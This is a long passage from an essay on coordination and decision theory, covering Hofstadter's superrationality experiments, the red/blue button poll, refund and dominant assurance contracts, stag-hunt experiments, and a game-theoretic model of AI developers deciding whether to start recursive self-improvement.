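Hofstadter thought that rational players would cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma with strangers. He called people who reason this way superrational. His argument, which first appeared in his *Scientific American* column in 1983, goes roughly like this:

1. All the players are in the same position, and all of them are rational.
2. A valid argument persuades every rational thinker, just as a correct division gives everyone the same answer.
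3. So if reasoning alone settles what to do, all the players will do the same thing.
4. Every player knows this, and knows that the others know it.
5. Each player does better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.
6. So each player should cooperate.

A causal theorist can accept everything up to the fifth step. If defecting is the rational choice, all rational players will defect, know that the others will too, and regret how little they get. The last step follows only if players should compare just the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. That is a good principle for an evidential theorist who is certain that everyone will choose alike, but a causal theorist rejects it.

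Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends. Each sent him a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which counted as their move against each of the other 19. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. The friends would earn $57 each if they all cooperated and $19 each if they all defected. He asked them not to consult anyone and to care only about their own winnings.

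Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors won $43 each and the cooperators won $15. Any cooperator would have won $39 by switching alone. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his letter wouldn't affect anybody else's. The philosopher Dan Dennett cooperated, saying he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Chris Morgan tossed a coin and also cooperated.

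Hofstadter was dismayed, but his friends hadn't really tested the argument. His letter called them all very bright but didn't say they were all perfectly rational, which he later wished he had stressed. He also thought the cooperators had given the wrong reasons. The result does count against relying on the argument among ordinary clever people, because a player who cooperates may find that hardly anyone else followed the same reasoning.

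One friend, Scott Buresh, came close to the superrational argument and then defected. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate. He was close, since 30% of the group did. But he then treated the others' choices as fixed and calculated that defecting would earn him more. Hofstadter complained that he should have assumed he was typical in that calculation too. A causal theorist would say that Buresh used the evidence correctly, because his feelings were a clue to what the others would do, but his final choice couldn't change what they did.

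### When the best shared choice is random

If everyone reasons alike, choosing the same thing can be a disaster. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", 20 people each receive a letter offering them $1 billion. They can claim it by sending a telegram, but if more than one person does, nobody gets anything. All 20 therefore lose if they all reply or if none does.

The best they can do without communicating is to follow the same random rule. If each replies with probability 1/20, the chance that exactly one replies is (19/20)^19, or about 38%. Each person then has almost a 2% chance of becoming a billionaire.

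People who lose the roll will want to reply anyway, since they have no chance of winning otherwise. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to follow the die. But a causal theorist can ask why anyone should follow it once it has landed badly. If the other 19 follow their own dice, there is about a 38% chance that none of them has replied, in which case a telegram from someone who lost the roll would win the billion.

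Hofstadter put the idea to his readers with a real "luring lottery". The prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries, and people could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 readers would think seriously about it. If each of them had rolled a 6,667-sided die and entered once only if it landed on a chosen face, there would have been about 1.5 entries on average. The average prize would have been nearly $520,000, counting the 22% chance that nobody entered.

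More than 2,000 readers wrote in, and 1,133 of them asked for one entry each. Those entries alone would have cut the prize to $883. Another 33 readers asked for a million entries each, and 14 asked for a googolplex, a number with far too many digits to write out, so the prize was effectively zero. Many who sent a single entry congratulated themselves on cooperating, but Hofstadter thought the true cooperators were the people who rolled the die, lost and sent nothing.

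In the button poll, superrational voters would do badly if they chose at random. If 101 voters all toss fair coins, about 23 die on average. If they are all certain to choose alike, nobody dies whichever colour they choose, so the argument gives them no reason to prefer blue or red. They have a reason to prefer one colour only if some voters aren't like them.

### How alike people have to be

Hofstadter's friends were similar people but not identical reasoners, and they split 14 to 6. A superrational player can reply that partial similarity is enough, as it was for Lewis's prisoners. It can be, but how much similarity is needed depends on the payoffs. In Hofstadter's game, if each other player makes the same choice as you with probability *p*, you earn an average of 3*p* dollars from each of them by cooperating and 5 − 4*p* by defecting. Evidential theory therefore favors cooperating if *p*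 is above 5/7, or about 71%.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that one person's choice is evidence about another's. Suppose a player knows that 70% of the others will defect. A player who defects will match 70% of them, but one who cooperates will match only 30%. The average is 50%, the same as for a coin toss, and the player learns nothing about the others from their own choice. Lewis therefore defines reliability as an average of this kind, which shows whether the others are more likely to cooperate if the player does.

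So a person's choice is evidence of what others will choose only if that person is unsure what they will do. The lone voter's calculation for the button poll left this evidence out, and including it changes the numbers enormously.

Suppose a voter thinks that every blue share from 25% to 75% is equally likely, and treats their own press as a random draw from the whole electorate. A random voter is three times as likely to press blue if the share is 75% as if it is 25%. After pressing blue, the voter should therefore think a share of 75% is three times as likely as one of 25%. Their estimate of the chance that blue loses should fall from 50% to 37.5% if they press blue, and rise to 62.5% if they press red.

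The table compares this voter with one who thinks that blue will get between 10% and 40%, out of 8 billion people.

| Possible blue share (all values in the range equally likely) | Other deaths to expect after pressing blue | Other deaths to expect after pressing red |
|---|---|---|
| 25–75% | 1.17 billion | 1.83 billion |
| 10–40% | 2.24 billion | 1.92 billion |

On causal theory, the first voter saves one other life on average by pressing blue. On evidential theory, pressing blue goes with 667 million fewer deaths, so the voter's own 37.5% risk of dying hardly matters. For the second voter, evidential theory favours red, because pressing blue goes with 320 million more deaths. Blue is certain to lose in this case, so pressing it only suggests that more people have pressed blue and will die.

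A voter who isn't sure which theory is right may lean towards evidential theory simply because its numbers are so much bigger. If lives count equally on both theories, a one-in-a-million confidence in the evidential answer would count for 667 lives to the first voter, compared with about one for the causal answer. This assumes that people should weigh decision theories against each other as they weigh ordinary possibilities, which is controversial.

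A better reason to distrust the numbers is that voters can't treat themselves as randomly chosen people. Before they press a button, they know whether blue felt natural or reckless, and perhaps that they spent ten minutes talking themselves out of it. Those feelings are already evidence about other people, and causal and evidential theorists can use them equally well. The theorists disagree only about the further evidence from pressing the button, which may be very slight for someone who knows their own mind well.

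According to Neal, a Newcomb problem is genuine only if, once a person's choice is given, nothing they know about themselves, including which way they were leaning, changes how likely the prediction is to be right. Neal describes realistic set-ups that roughly meet this condition, with predictors who are only moderately accurate, and argues that people in them should still take both boxes. Neal likewise concludes that people should defect in the prisoner's dilemma and stay at home in large elections. But those conclusions assume the narrow motives that the puzzles usually give people, and Neal notes that most real voters have other motives.

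A person's own doubts can also be evidence that others have doubts, and even small doubts can be enough to undo cooperation. The mathematician Bob Wolf, who had defected in Hofstadter's game, invented another in which 20 former classmates each sit alone in front of a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays more on average only if there is at least a 10% chance that all 19 others hold back too. If they decide independently, each of them must be at least 89% likely to do so.

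Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should press the button, but Wolf said he would press it without hesitation. Hofstadter then saw how even slight doubt could lead people to press it. Someone who feels doubt realizes that the others probably feel it too, which makes not pressing riskier and the doubt stronger. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and feared that quick thinkers would fall into it sooner than slow ones.

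### Voting as a bloc

In the 2023 debates about the pill version of the button poll, one participant proposed a formula for voters who expect others to choose as they do. It sorts the electorate into three groups. *B* is the share who will press blue whatever happens, *C* is the share who will press the same button as the voter (including the voter), and the rest will press red. Pressing blue rather than red then has one of three results:

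- If *B* is already above one half, it changes nothing.
- If *B* is below one half but *B* + *C* is above it, it saves a share *B* of the electorate.
- If *B* + *C* is below one half, it costs *C* + *S*, where *S* is the extra weight that the voter puts on their own life.

Here is one case of each for 8 billion voters.

| *B* | *C* | *B* + *C* | Effect of the bloc pressing blue rather than red |
|---|---|---|---|
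| 55% | 20% | 75% | None: blue wins anyway |
| 35% | 20% | 55% | Saves 2.8 billion people |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | Kills 1.6 billion more people, including the voter |

*S* is the number of other people the voter would let die to save themselves, expressed, like *B* and *C*, as a share of the electorate. A voter who would sacrifice 800 strangers has an *S* of 800 divided by 8 billion, or 0.00001%, which is too small to visibly change the table. *S* reaches 1% only if the voter would let 80 million people die.

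Nobody knows *B*, so the voter has to average over the possibilities. Suppose the bloc is 10% of the electorate and *B* is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 60%. There is a 25% chance that the bloc decides the result, saving 45% of the electorate on average, and a 50% chance that it falls short and loses its own 10%. On average, blue saves 6.25% more of the electorate than red, or 500 million lives. If *B* is instead anywhere from 5% to 45%, there is a 12.5% chance that the bloc decides the result and an 87.5% chance that it falls short. Red then saves about 275 million more lives than blue on average.

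If *B* is zero, nobody outside the bloc will press blue, so the bloc saves no one by pressing it. Its members would survive whichever button they pressed if the bloc were large enough, but pressing blue would kill them if it were too small. The bloc therefore has a reason to press blue only if some people outside it will do so regardless.

When large groups vote together, the vote is less likely to end close to a tie, so a single press is less likely to be decisive. But a group that votes together can also close a gap too large for one voter. One defender of red estimates that these effects together might make a press about a hundred times as influential, but thinks the chance of changing the result would still be negligible, at around 1 in 100 million or 1 in a billion.

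In a close vote, about 4 billion lives depend on the result, so even a 1-in-a-billion chance of changing it saves four people on average. But if blue loses, everyone who chose blue dies.

A single voter who thinks that any blue share from 25% to 75% is equally likely saves one other life on average by pressing blue, at a 50% risk of dying. A bloc of 100 such voters is a hundred times as likely to be decisive, so it saves 100 others on average. It also loses 50 of its own members on average, so it still saves two lives for every one it loses.

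The bloc makes blue easier to choose for people who value their own life more than a stranger's. The lone voter should press red if they value their own life at more than twice a stranger's. In the bloc of 100, where the other 99 members count as ordinary strangers, red is better only if the voter values their own life at more than 101 times a stranger's. A parent who wouldn't risk their life for one stranger might accept the same risk to save a hundred, but they would have to believe that the other 99 will choose whatever they choose.

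That belief is hardest to justify for voters who change sides at the last moment. The same defender of red expects most people who reason as he does to press red. If he then pressed blue on an impulse, he would have no reason to think that they had felt the same impulse. Hofstadter makes a similar point about superrational players, who can expect others to give the same answer only if their shared reasoning leads to it.

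Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, relies on shared reasoning of this kind. Its followers ask what everyone who reasons as they do should choose, and treat all those choices as a single decision. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game (2026)* applies this to altruists who submit strategies for a game in which the strategies can take account of each other. The paper works out what each altruist should submit if the other submissions are fixed, and what they should all submit if they are bound to choose alike. Both methods favour altruism that depends on how the other player behaves. The method matters more in the button poll, where it can decide whether a voter with an ordinary attachment to life should press blue.

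### Treating a choice as a sign

People often act as though a sign of a good result were as valuable as the result itself. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold an arm in cold water before and after exercising. Between the two tests, the researchers told some that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told others the opposite. In the second test, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told went with a long life, although how long they kept an arm in the water couldn't have made their hearts healthier.

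This is the behaviour that critics of evidential theory find absurd. Lewis complained in 1981 that the theory amounts to managing the news and makes the ostrich with its head in the sand look rational. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think Newcomb's problem is a poor example, because functional decision theory gives the same answer there as evidential theory without sharing this fault. They offer a different case instead. An evidential theorist could also deny that the theory recommends what the students in the cold water did. Someone who knows they are holding on just to look healthy can no longer take their endurance as a sign of health, so the trick works only on people who don't notice they are doing it.

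Quattrone and Tversky then tested whether people think about voting in the same way. They asked 315 undergraduates to imagine supporting the same party in a two-party election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a summary by graduate students, each party had 4 million supporters, and another 4 million people were independents.

Some students read that the independents would decide the election, because supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win. In both versions, one student's vote would add one to their party's total. But only in the turnout version could a student take their own decision to vote as a sign that their party would win, because similar people would probably decide the same way.

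More students said they would vote in that version. They were also more likely to think their decision would affect whether other supporters voted, which is why Quattrone and Tversky call the effect the "voter's illusion". Evidential theory could justify voting because voting is a good sign, but neither theory can justify believing that one private vote makes other people vote.

The Wikisum notes object that answers to a hypothetical survey may not match what people do in a real election. The students may also have felt that loyal supporters had more of a duty to vote when turnout would decide the result, which would make them keener to vote even if they weren't confused about what their vote could cause. But that wouldn't explain why they expected their own vote to influence other people's. If voters in the button poll think the same way, some of them press blue partly because they feel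 that doing so will lead others to press it too. They are wrong about that, but their presses still count toward the blue total, so anyone trying to predict the result has to include them.

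## When a clearly safe option stays open

Voters in the button poll have to guess what other people will press because pressing either button can lead to deaths. If the rules changed so that people who press blue survived even when blue lost, everyone would live however the vote went, and voters would no longer need to guess.

### The poll with a refund

This refund version removes the dilemma because only blue voters were in danger. Pressing red no longer protects anyone, and blue voters don't need rescuing.

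It also leaves nothing to decide. To see what a refund does when people have something to gain, suppose a blue majority also wins $100 for everyone, whichever button they pressed. The table shows one voter's winnings in a group of 101. The last row adds a $1 consolation prize for anyone who presses blue and loses.

| | 51 or more others press blue | Exactly 50 others press blue | 49 or fewer others press blue |
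|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **Blue, with a refund** | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| **Blue, with a refund and a $1 prize** | $100 | $100 | $1 |

With the refund, blue weakly dominates red even for a selfish voter, the reverse of the original poll. The voter doesn't need to estimate what share of people will press blue or decide whether their own choice is evidence about what others will choose.

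Without the $1 prize, blue could still lose. If all 101 people press red, none of them can win the $100 by switching alone, so all-red is an equilibrium. The prize removes that equilibrium because whenever blue is losing, anyone who pressed red would have done better by pressing blue. Blue therefore wins in every remaining equilibrium, and nobody has to pay the prize.

### Paying for a dike

Many fundraisers also promise to return donors' money if the campaign misses its target. Their task is harder than the one in the refund poll, because donors pay when the campaign succeeds.

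Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. A lower dike is useless. The table below shows the payoffs for one resident. The third row adds a mayor who promises to start work only if enough people volunteer.

| | Too few others help | Enough others help |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays at home** | 0 | 950 |
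| **Helps, with no promise** | −100 | 900 |
| **Helps, with the mayor's promise** | 0 | 900 |

Without the mayor's promise, staying at home is better in both columns. In the left column a helper wastes their effort, and in the right column a person who stays at home gets the dike without working for it, which economists call free riding. The promise solves the problem of wasted effort but not free riding, since 950 for staying at home is still more than 900 for helping.

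Pressing blue in the original poll is like helping to build a dike that costs contributors nothing if enough people help. The only drawback is the risk of failure, so a refund if the project fails is enough to deal with it.

The mayor could also prevent free riding by starting work only if everyone in town agrees to help. Anyone who stays at home then gains nothing, whatever the others do. But if even one person refuses, the work never starts and the town floods, so people who expect a refusal may not bother walking to the town hall to sign up.

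Refunds can do better when people choose how much to give. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, have an example that, put into dollars, involves a $100 streetlight worth $60 to each of two neighbours. If neither offers anything, neither can gain by offering alone, because they would have to pay $100 for something worth $60 to them. Staying in the dark is therefore an equilibrium, but Bagnoli and Lipman think it is an implausible one:

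1. Offering more than $60 can only lead to a loss, so neither neighbour does it.
2. Each neighbour can work this out about the other, so each knows that an offer below $40 can't pay for the light.
3. A failed offer costs nothing, so an offer that might succeed is at least as good as one that can't. Each neighbour therefore offers at least $40.

This reasoning leaves only the equilibria in which the offers add up to exactly $100, such as $50 each or $45 and $55. Bagnoli and Lipman prove a version of this result for any number of people, as long as the light is worth more to them in total than it costs. They assume that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which they admit is a very strong assumption. People who don't know this may offer too little and hope that others make up the difference.

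Tabarrok's solution is to add a bonus, like the $1 prize in the poll. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a project is worth $100 to each person, and an organizer asks each of them for $80. Suppose there are ten people and the organizer needs all of them to accept. If anyone refuses, those who accepted pay nothing and receive, say, $5 each. A person who accepts gains $20 if the other nine do too and $5 otherwise, while a person who refuses gets nothing. Accepting is strictly dominant, so Tabarrok calls the arrangement a dominant assurance contract.

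If the crowdfunding campaign succeeds, the organizer pays no refund bonus. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, compare this with deposit insurance, which can stop a bank run simply by making depositors confident that they would get their money back.

The contract is less effective if the organizer doesn't need everyone to accept. If nine acceptances were enough, a person who expected the other nine to accept would refuse and enjoy the project for free. But an organizer who needs everyone has to be sure that the project is worth more than $80 to each person. If it is worth only $50 to one of them, that person refuses and the organizer owes nine bonuses.

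*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, doubts that such contracts can raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who all value a project above some minimum. Tabarrok's own model of people with private values also suggests that the contracts raise little. Suppose each person values the project at anything from nothing to $1, with every amount equally likely. The most profitable contract then needs about half the people to accept, and it succeeds about half the time. The organizer's expected takings grow only with the square root of the number of people. With 100 people, the project is worth about $50 in total, but by Tabarrok's formula the organizer expects only about $2 after bonuses, before paying for the project itself. With 10,000 people, the project is worth about $5,000 and the organizer expects about $20.

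### Refunds in experiments

*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) reports the experiment closest to the button poll. Ten Canadian students each received 10 tokens per round and privately chose to give all of them or none. If at least five gave, all ten received a reward. If fewer than five gave, those who had given lost their tokens in some sessions and got them back in others. The table covers the sessions that lasted 25 rounds.

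| Reward for each student | Successful rounds without a refund | Successful rounds with a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tokens | 1 in one group, 0 in another | 4 |
| 20 tokens | 2 | 8 |
| 30 tokens | 1 in one group, 2 in another | 10 |

The refund helped at every level, but groups still missed the target in most rounds. Even with a refund, students who gave finished each successful round 10 tokens behind those who didn't, so everyone had a reason to hope that five others would give. A large enough reward also worked without a refund. When the reward was 85 tokens, the group succeeded in 23 of 25 rounds.

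The table has only one refund group per row, which is weak evidence by itself. But Cadsby and Maynes also ran sessions in which students could give any number of tokens, and across all 28 sessions with the same target, the refund's effect was far too large to be due to chance.

In three less encouraging experiments, reported by Dawes, Orbell and colleagues in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), a money-back guarantee worked no better than no guarantee. People gave more when the rules made everyone pay a fair share if the project succeeded. Dawes and colleagues suspected that the guarantee undermines itself, because anyone who expects it to persuade others has less reason to give.

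For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households in Florida asking for money to buy computers for a university research centre, and promised half of them a refund if the appeal fell short. Of the 1,500 households with the promise, 91 gave a total of $3,017. Of the 1,500 without it, 92 gave $2,492. The promise raised 21% more money without attracting more donors. Money already in hand had a much larger effect, as appeals that started with 67% of the cost covered raised $3,260, compared with $581 for those that started with 10%.

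Bonuses seem to do better than plain refunds. Cason and colleagues gave groups of ten students two minutes to fund projects that were worth more to the group than they cost. Groups reached the target in 43.5% of campaigns with a plain refund and 60.5% when donors to a failed campaign also got a bonus of 20%. Failed campaigns fell short by an average of 29 experimental dollars out of 300 with the bonus and 86 without it. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a newer experiment with yes-or-no choices, in which owners decided whether to sell property to a buyer who needed several of them to agree. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a bonus met the threshold nearly twice as often as those without.

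### The stag hunt

A refund only works if somebody can give back what people put in. In the stag hunt, a hunter who waits all day for a stag can't get the day back. The stag hunt comes from a story Jean-Jacques Rousseau told in 1755, in which any hunter will leave his post if a hare comes within reach.

In a version for two people, suppose half a stag feeds a hunter's family for four days and a hare feeds it for three.

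| | Other hunter goes for the stag | Other hunter goes for a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter goes for the stag** | 4 days | 0 days |
| **Hunter goes for a hare** | 3 days | 3 days |

A hunter who follows the maximin rule chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. Hunting the stag could yield nothing, while hunting hares always yields three days' food, so the hunter chooses hares. The rule ignores probability. The hunter would still choose hares if half a stag fed a family for a month and the other hunter had never left his post.

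A hunter who wants the most food on average should consider how likely the other hunter is to go for the stag. If that probability is *p*, going for the stag yields an average of 4*p* days of food, while a hare yields 3. The stag is better if *p* is above 75%. In general, *p* has to be above the value of a hare divided by the value of half a stag.

Game theorists call an option risk dominant if it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to choose either option. Here, the stag would bring two days' food on average at those odds, less than hares would, so hares are risk dominant. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* describes the game as a choice between productivity and security and treats the hare as the risk dominant option. The hare is risk dominant only if it is worth more than half as much as a share of the stag. If half a stag fed a family for ten days,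 a hunter would need to be only 30% confident that the other would hunt the stag, so the stag would be risk dominant, though hares would still be the maximin choice.

The same calculation works for two friends in the button poll, where both must press blue for blue to win. For a selfish friend, as for any selfish voter, blue is only as good as red if it is certain to win. A friend who values both lives equally takes the same risk by pressing blue, but also values the chance of saving the other, so they should press blue if they think the other is more likely than not to do so.

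Some stag hunts are much safer than Rousseau's. Brian Skyrms, the philosopher who wrote *The Stag Hunt*, includes David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If one doesn't row, it makes no difference whether the other does, so neither loses anything by rowing. The rowers are therefore closer to voters with a refund than to hunters who might go hungry.

### The slide to the lowest effort

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran a larger stag hunt with students at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991) gives the details in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In each round, every student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents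 times their own effort. The researchers then announced the lowest effort and the group played again.

| Own effort | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest effort in the group is 4 | Lowest effort in the group is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | Impossible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | Impossible | Impossible | $0.70 |

Everyone earns the most if all choose 7. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents whatever the others do, so it is the maximin choice. Any effort level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it.

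A player who raises their effort by one step pays 10 cents and receives 20 cents only if everyone else's effort is at least as high. The raise is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of that is above one half. With one partner, that partner must be more likely than not to match the higher effort. With 15 others choosing independently, each must be more than 95% likely to match it.

In the first round, the students chose many different efforts. Within ten rounds, 72% of them were choosing the lowest. No group kept its effort high, although every student would have earned nearly twice as much if all had chosen 7 than if all had chosen 1.

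The researchers then removed the cost of effort. A student who chose 7 now lost nothing if someone else chose 1, just as a blue voter with a refund loses nothing. 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When the researchers brought the cost back, effort collapsed faster than before, and 84% of students reached the lowest level within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game, but several rounds of almost perfect cooperation hadn't made them trust each other with money at risk.

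Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. A student in a fixed pair could choose a high effort and wait for the partner to follow. In a group of 15, doing this would have been expensive and probably useless. Students who changed partners every round showed no clear trend toward higher or lower effort.

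A related experiment with groups of nine based payoffs on the median effort instead of the lowest. It therefore took five timid players to spoil the result for everyone, rather than one as in the first game. Effort no longer fell over the rounds, and almost every group settled at its first-round median.

A group stuck at the lowest effort has failed, but nobody in it is in danger. Each student takes home 70 cents and misses out on another 60. In the button poll, by contrast, people die if a majority chooses red.

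### Candles in a flammable house

In a stag hunt, the cautious option is to stay out of a joint project. Sometimes, though, the joint project is to do nothing, and the danger comes from anyone who goes ahead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines this kind of choice for AI developers. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds a better one. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer, who works on game theory, heard people disagree about whether the decision to start this process is a prisoner's dilemma, so he wrote a small model to find out when it is.

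Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start. A player who starts gains 1, but each start also does expected damage *r* to both players. If the risks add up, two starts do twice as much damage as one. The table shows one player's payoff at three levels of risk.

| | Payoff | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players start | 1 − 2*r* | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
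| Only this player starts | 1 − *r* | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only the other player starts | −*r* | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. So starting is strictly dominant if *r* is below 1, and holding back is strictly dominant if *r* is above 1.

At *r* = 1/4, both players start and both are better off than if neither had. At *r* = 3/4, both start and both are worse off, which is a prisoner's dilemma and happens only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 3/2, starting is a mistake, because it does the player more harm than good. People who think the process is extremely dangerous for whoever starts it are therefore not describing a prisoner's dilemma, at least if the risks add together.

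But the risks may overlap. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Then a second player who starts adds no danger once the first has started. If both players start, each gets 1 − *r* instead of 1 − 2*r*. With *r* = 3/2, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Other player starts | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player starts** | −1/2 | −1/2 |
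| **Player holds back** | −3/2 | 0 |

This is a stag hunt in which holding back corresponds to hunting the stag. If the other player holds back, a player does best to hold back too. If the other player starts, the damage will happen anyway, and a player who also starts at least gets the benefit. Conitzer thinks this resembles an argument people give for going ahead.

He illustrates it with a story about two people who each rent half of a house. They both like candles, but the builders may have used extremely flammable materials. If they did, one candle in either half will burn down the whole house. The two people are sure to escape, but they will lose everything they have there. Someone living there alone would never light a candle. But if your neighbour is going to light one, not lighting your own won't save your belongings, so you may as well enjoy the candlelight.

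Maximin leads to a strange result here. Lighting a candle guarantees −1/2 and holding back risks −3/2, so under maximin both tenants light their candles, just as the hunters went after hares. This protects each tenant from losing everything without even having had the candlelight.

A player who wants the best average outcome should hold back if the other player has at least a 1/*r* chance of holding back too. That threshold is 67% when *r* is 3/2 and 10% when *r* is 10. The greater the danger, the less trust a player needs, because even a small chance of avoiding the disaster is worth more than the benefit of starting.

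Conitzer suspects that the risks fall somewhere between adding up fully and not adding up at all. This matters for the argument that someone else will do it anyway. A player who joins a rival gains 1 but adds some damage, so joining makes sense only if the added damage to that player is less than 1. The second start therefore has to be less than two-thirds as damaging as the first when *r* is 3/2, and less than a tenth as damaging when *r* is 10. For someone who believes the danger is enormous, joining makes sense only if they also believe that the second project adds almost nothing to it.

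Conitzer asks how two sensible people could end up lighting candles in such a house, which seems crazy. His best answer is that they got there gradually. For years they lit tiny candles that gave off little heat, and nothing happened. Then the shops started selling only large ones. The tenants now think the risk is high, but they are so used to candles in the evening that each still expects the other to light one. AI developers may be in a similar position, since they have grown used to each other pushing ahead with less ambitious systems. Conitzer thinks the players should be able to agree on the safer course, because the large candles have changed the game.

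They may find it harder if they disagree about the danger. A player who believes that *r* is 3/4 will start no matter what the other does, even if the risks overlap completely. Even if the other player is right that *r* is 3/2, holding back won't prevent the damage. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with the more optimistic player deciding for both. Conitzer worries that his story makes the risks of recursive self-improvement sound better understood than they are.

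### When people can simply refrain

"Just don't do it" is good advice for a tenant who lives alone, because the person who would light the candle would also lose the furniture. In the prisoner's dilemma at *r* = 3/4, a player who starts keeps the whole benefit but bears only half the damage they cause. If the law made each player compensate the other for their share of that damage, a player would lose 1/2 overall by starting and nothing by holding back, whatever the other did, so both would hold back. At *r* = 1/4, a player would still gain by starting. Compensation would therefore stop only the projects that do more harm than good, but it doesn't help if the damage is too great for anyone to pay for or leaves nobody to compensate.

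People also need to be allowed to abstain. The button poll doesn't let anyone do that, though red's defenders often talk as though pressing red meant staying out and had no effect on blue voters. Suppose people could stay out, and that 40 of 101 want to press blue while the other 61 just want to be safe. If blue needs 51 presses, staying out has the same effect as pressing red, and the 40 die. If blue needs only a majority of the people who press a button, the 61 can all stay out and blue wins by 40 to 0. Staying out then protects the chooser without counting against blue. Waiting can sometimes do the same, if nothing gets worse in the meantime.

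Even when people can refrain, refraining may not help unless others do too. If risks add up, a player who holds back always spares both players some damage. But in the flammable house, one tenant's restraint prevents no damage once the other has lit a candle. The tenants can solve this with a promise like the mayor's, in which each agrees to leave the candles unlit only if the other agrees too. A tenant who agrees loses nothing if the other refuses, because the promise then binds neither of them.

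Once each tenant believes that the other's candles will stay in the drawer, neither wants to break the promise, because lighting a candle would only put their own furniture at risk. Players in the prisoner's dilemma could make a similar promise, but each would still gain by breaking it, so they would need some way to catch and punish cheating.

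## What people choose in polls and experiments

Voters in the button poll can't make promises to each other, so each has to guess how many others will press blue. The obvious evidence is what people say they would press.

### Majorities for blue

| Poll | Answers | Blue | Red | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, April 2023 | About 3,700 | 70% | 30% | – |
| Pill version on Twitter, August 2023 | 68,774 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
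| Urban's version on Twitter, April 2026 | Over 95,500 | 57.9% | 42.1% | – |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 562 | 64% | 19% | 17% |

The figures in the first three rows come from Know Your Meme. The Reddit row leaves out about 300 people who only wanted to see the results. Pirate Wires reports that the YouTuber MrBeast asked his own audience Urban's question and got nearly the same result.

Anyone who came across the Reddit and Twitter polls could answer them. With 95,500 votes, Urban's poll would have a usual margin of error of only 0.3 points, but that is misleading because the voters chose whether to take part. YouGov picked people from its panel to resemble adult American citizens and weighted their answers by age, education, past votes and other characteristics. People volunteer for the panel, so this isn't a random sample either, but it is much closer to one.

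YouGov also let people say they weren't sure, which isn't an option in the button poll itself. Blue would have won even if everyone who was unsure had pressed red. Blue led in every group for which YouGov published figures, including Republicans, who chose it over red by 49% to 32%.

The two Twitter polls differed in whose choices counted. The pill version was about "everyone responding to this poll", while Urban's was about everyone in the world. Some people might trust other Twitter users to choose blue but not trust eight billion strangers to, which could explain part of the seven-point difference. But the polls also reached different people almost three years apart, so there's no way to tell whether the wording had an effect.

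In 2026 the AI company Opper put Urban's question to 50 language models for its *AI Roundtable Poll*, and 25 of the 49 votes counted were for blue. One different vote would have given red the majority. Each model voted only once, so a second run might well have gone to red.

### Party colours

In the United States, blue is the Democrats' colour and red is the Republicans', so some Americans may have picked a button because of its party colour. To check this, YouGov randomly split its 1,112 respondents into two groups. The 562 in the table saw blue and red buttons, while the other 550 saw the same question with yellow replacing blue and purple replacing red. In the second group, 62% chose yellow, 24% chose purple and 14% weren't sure. Yellow's share was two points lower than blue's, but chance could easily produce a difference of up to about eight points between the groups.

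The totals could still hide opposite effects on the two parties' supporters, so the next table divides people by their 2024 presidential vote, with group sizes in brackets.

| | Blue or yellow | Red or purple | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris voters, blue and red buttons (227) | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Trump voters, blue and red buttons (198) | 52% | 32% | 16% |
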